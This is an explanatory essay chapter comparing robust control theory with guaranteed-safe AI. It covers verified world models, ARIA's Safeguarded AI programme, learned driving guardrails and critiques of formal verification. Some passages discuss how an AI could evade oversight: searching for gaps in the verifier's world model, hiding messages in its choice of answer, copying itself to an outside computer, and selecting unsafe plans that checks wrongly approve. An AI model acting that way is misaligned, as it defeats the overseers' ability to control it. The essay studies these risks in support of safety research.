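The Harrier engineers did not rely on their experimental controller for safety, and some researchers want to treat powerful AI systems the same way. The AI would propose actions, and people would carry out only those that come with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of such approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue there that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains, so high confidence requires a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The resulting guarantee has the same form as in robust control, except that the model describes the world instead of the plant.

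### World model, specification and verifier

The framework adds three components to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can check each output, such as a plan or a program, without examining how the AI produced it, so the AI can remain a black box.

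Each part has a counterpart in control. The last column uses the one-state plant from the section on predictive control.

| Guaranteed-safe AI | Robust control | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | controller | the planner and its feedback |
| World model | nominal model and uncertainty set | x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Safety specification | performance requirement | x stays between −1 and 1 |
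| Certificate from the verifier | Lyapunov function, matrix inequality or bound on μ | errors between −0.2 and 0.2 stay in that range |
| Premise that the model covers the real world | premise that the plant lies in the set | real disturbances never exceed 0.1 |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics are at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model, and its proof covers every possible world, which corresponds to an unbounded uncertainty set in robust control.

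A sound abstraction may leave out detail but must not leave out anything the real system can do. Let X be the set of real states and A the set of states in the simplified model. A relation a assigns to each real state the abstract states that describe it. The real dynamics f and the model's dynamics g each give a probability distribution over next states. The abstraction is sound if

f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

reading each composition from left to right. In words, if the real system takes a step and we then describe its new state, the result must be one that the model allows from a description of the old state.

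A simple example is an abstract model of the tube controller's error, e⁺ = 0.5e + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. The model has only two states, "inside" for errors of magnitude at most 0.2 and "outside" for larger ones. From "inside" the error can only stay "inside", and from "outside" it can move to either state. This model omits almost all detail about the error, but it is sound, and it is enough to prove that an error that starts within 0.2 stays there. If w can reach 0.12, an error of 0.2 can grow to 0.22. The model doesn't include that step, so it is no longer sound.

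Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. A model that allows every transition is sound for any system, but it can't rule out any harm. It is harder to find a model that is sound and still excludes enough transitions to prove something useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, since such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The world model includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for all of them. Robust control treats disturbances the same way.

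The framework asks for a conservative overapproximation only where this is feasible, and it also admits probabilistic models that may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps. With probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

the model is right at every step, so the policy meets the specification in reality with at least that probability. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.37. The true probability may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm. But a bound of 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and it would take about 300,000 independent trials without a single model error to establish that with 95 per cent confidence.

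Supporters of the framework point out that a guarantee over a short period can still be useful. With ε = 0.001, the bound over 10 steps is 0.99. But a hundred such periods add up to 1,000 steps, so shorter periods help only if a check between them can detect that the model has failed.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In its original thesis, ARIA proposed that people and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The programme was to demonstrate such a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain. Nine research teams joined the applications part of the programme, according to the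 University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan then changed twice. ARIA first cancelled a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let the existing projects finish.

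Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, when she set out the programme's new direction in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The thesis reports that the programme has redirected the £18 million intended for machine learning to an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents can write and check formal models and proofs. It adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Energy grids, supply chains and medical devices remain later goals.

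ARIA reports no demonstration in which an AI system with such a guarantee controls a physical process. The nearest work it describes concerns pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* notes that the new thesis moves away from machine learning for world models, which HASH continues to work on.

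Ammann's main precedent comes from HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software components withstood prolonged attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs about software can hold in a working machine. It is much weaker evidence for verified world models, because proving that attackers cannot take over a helicopter's software does not require a model that predicts the weather or the pilot's behaviour.

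### Control theory for AI agents

Other researchers have borrowed the methods of control theory without its guarantees. Filters can block harmful outputs from language models, but refusing to act isn't always safe, as when an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore train a guardrail that can both detect danger and take over.

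The guardrail uses a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure. In their driving test, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)).

If V is negative, no policy can avoid a failure. The guardrail estimates V for each action the AI proposes and replaces any action that would make failure unavoidable. This is the same kind of safety filter as a control barrier function, except that a small language model learns V and the fallback policy by trial and error in a simulator, from text descriptions of the scene.

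The table shows how often different guardrails brought the simulated car to its goal. The general-purpose models received only a prompt.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail trained on text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on long-term consequences clearly helped but did not produce a guarantee, since the guardrail still failed in almost a fifth of the runs. The guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover, flagging as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its fallback policy failed to keep the car safe.

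In another test, the AI could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. The guardrail's advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Each simulated driver represents one possible person, but a robust guarantee would have to cover a set of possible people. Pandya and colleagues say their method needs simulators that measure safety outcomes reliably, which many tasks for AI agents still lack.

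*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues more broadly that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. It divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical circuits to society, and proposes controllers for each layer. Engineers could then analyse mathematically how these controllers interact. Perrier expects the objection that modern AI is too large and nonlinear for this, and replies that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertainty and that even approximate models can yield useful bounds.

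The paper's worked example treats a model's weights w as the state of a linear system and a safety score as the measurement y = cᵀw + v, where v is noise and the vector c is known. It then designs an LQG controller to estimate the weights and correct them. A single score measures only one combination of the weights, so if there is more than one weight and training noise affects them all, errors in the rest of the estimate would grow without limit. The joint optimality that Perrier claims for the estimator and controller also guarantees no margin for model error, as Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978. Moving from LQG to robust control would require a bound on how far a real network departs from the linear model, which the paper doesn't give.

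### How much a world model has to predict

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI respond to doubts about world models by arguing that such a model may not need to contain much. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one defender notes that engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. Similarly, the world model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, over the range of outputs the AI can produce.

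A critic in the same discussion answers that conservatism does not replace the ability to predict. Suppose an AI writes code that may contain a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to defenders. If the world model cannot distinguish flawed code from safe code, a conservative verifier has to reject all such code. The critic thinks a model that could tell them apart would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI. The defender expects many uses to need deep but narrow knowledge, such as a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a chemical is safe to swallow. The critic doubts that such knowledge stays narrow, because almost anything can influence a variable that matters for safety.

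For code, the verifier can get around the critic's argument by rejecting any program that the AI submits without a proof. It then only has to check proofs, which takes far less intelligence than finding flaws. This works for flaws that the specification rules out, such as reading memory outside a permitted range, because the rules of a programming language define exactly what a program does.

The physical world has no such definition. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with these rules nobody could collect accurate enough data on the initial state of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one biological proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much of human RNA has no known function,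 and the calculations would require quantum chemistry.

The point about initial conditions is easier to answer, because a bound may not need the exact data that an exact prediction does. The tube controller keeps the state within its limits without predicting the disturbance. Supporters suggest a similar shortcut for biology. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. Conservative tests usually reject some acceptable cases, and this one would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also need a bound on errors in the predicted interactions between proteins, which is the knowledge Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

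The two sides disagree less about human behaviour than they seem to. Critics have asked how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and no one has published a useful one. Supporters concede that the approach does not suit chatbots or other tasks that depend on how particular people will act. They recommend it for well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains. The two sides still disagree about how much that would achieve. Supporters argue that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that anyone who built only such tools would lose out to developers of general AI.

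Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs to find only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while the verifier needs a model that covers every relevant consequence of every plan it approves.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to examine and test, but they are no more likely to be true, and a safety guarantee based on them is no more certain than they are.

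Ammann's thesis therefore includes monitoring, which compares observations with the world model while the system runs. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so a monitor that tests the model complements the proof. This is the reply to some critics who ask why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor. Control engineers also use a monitor in the Simplex architecture, where it switches to a simpler controller while recovery is still possible. Once an AI has released a pathogen or copied itself to an outside computer, a backup may be unable to recover the situation. In such cases the monitor would have to detect the model's error before the action takes effect.

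### Where the precedent holds

Robust control has measures of model error, such as the ν-gap, that show whether a feedback loop will tolerate the error. Nobody has an equally practical measure for a world model that contains people, markets or text. The ε of Dalrymple and colleagues comes closest. If the real and modelled probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most ε, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ follows. But the difference must stay within ε in every situation the AI can bring about, including those for which there are no data.

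A good record of predictions does not establish this. In the section on estimating error bounds, a badly wrong model predicted a plant's behavior perfectly under one controller and failed when the engineer changed the controller. Replacing people with an AI system, or one AI with another, also changes the controller.

Control engineers can also repeat their tests, for example by running a motor thousands of times while varying the load and widening the permitted range in stages. Such tests can refute an assumed bound but never confirm it, and those on the Gripen missed the manoeuvre that led to a crash. Tests of AI systems in society are harder to repeat because people adapt to the systems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

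Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials, even when conditions stay the same. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous car fails less than once in a million miles, it would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate is probably below that level after one million miles without an intervention, but a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. If a failure could kill millions of people, no number of failures would be acceptable as data for estimating the rate.

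Unlike a distillation column, a capable AI might look for gaps in the engineer's model. Robust control can handle an adversary whose actions stay within the uncertainty set. Errors outside the set are more dangerous, because an AI that searches for them can make them common even if they would otherwise be rare.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans a world model approves as safe is actually unsafe. An AI that picks an approved plan at random will rarely choose an unsafe one. Now suppose the AI picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 approved plans, and unsafe plans score highest because they skip precautions that would lower their scores. If the model's errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans is unsafe, in which case the AI will choose an unsafe plan even without hostile intent. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor estimate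 of the error rate among plans an optimiser selects.

One defence is to specify problems so tightly that only one answer is correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice of answer. Dalrymple envisages such problems, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast whose written introduction is by an AI model, and estimates that their answers could eventually support 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Tight specification prevents the AI from choosing an answer for its own purposes, but the correct answer to the specified problem can still fail because the model is wrong. For example, in the section on predictive control, the most profitable plan held the state exactly at its limit, where a disturbance that the model ignored pushed it over.

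Even with a sound world model, there may be no useful policy that meets the safety guarantee. Control engineers are familiar with this problem and can sometimes calculate the point at which it begins, such as the limit of 5/6 on disturbances to the one-state plant. For AI, that point depends on the task.

Suppose a car passes a pedestrian standing 2 metres from its path. We can't predict from psychology whether the person will step out, but there is a physical limit to how fast a person can move. The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, starting as soon as the person moves, and must stop before the person reaches its path. If people never move faster than 2 metres per second, the car has one second to stop and can travel at 18 kilometres per hour. If they may sprint at 8 metres per second, it has a quarter of a second and can travel at only 4.5 kilometres per hour. The second bound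 better reflects how fast people can move, but a car that obeyed it could hardly use an ordinary street. To let the car drive at normal speeds, the designer has to assume that people seldom sprint into traffic, which turns the worst-case guarantee into a probabilistic one.

There is no known limit on the effect of words comparable to a maximum speed for a moving object. If the model allows a person to respond to a sentence in any way at all, the verifier cannot approve any sentence. Excluding some responses would require a justified limit on what a sentence can make someone believe or do. By contrast, Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that no one can log into without the correct credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain listed pathogens. These specifications concern the machine itself, so the verifier can approve a useful policy even when the model makes very cautious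 assumptions about the people who use it.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. A small program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this program can be a few hundred lines of code. AI-written proofs partly answer an objection that seemed strong in 2024, when proving even simple properties of software took specialists a lot of work.

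AI could also help robust control, where engineers have no general method for finding Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems. Ammann proposes that AI search for such certificates, including neural networks, while a simple program checks them. Better search can also make guarantees less conservative, as branch-and-bound did for the pendulum controller. Some verification problems are NP-hard, so AI may not make all of them easy, but engineers need proofs only for the systems they build.

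None of this establishes that the real system lies within the model. A proof checker would have accepted a correct stability proof for the adaptive controllers in the Rohrs counterexamples, because the fault was in the assumed form of the plant. Ammann expects that, as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA likewise asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

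The remaining gap between model and system is relatively small in software, because engineers build computers to behave as the mathematical model of a program requires. A model of a power grid or a human body has to fit a system that already exists. Even for computers the fit is imperfect, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. For example, rapid access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row. Proofs about programs normally leave this effect out, which makes it the software counterpart of unmodeled dynamics in control theory.

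AI can help improve the bound by searching for counterexamples, proposing mechanisms that the engineers overlooked, and designing experiments to test them. Each discovery can show that the uncertainty set is too small, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the set is large enough. If the same AI helps write the world model and later acts under it, it could also exploit its own omissions. Ammann proposes that people audit the specifications and assumptions with the help of AI tools that point out edge cases and hidden premises. She writes that how far people can rely on that help depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.
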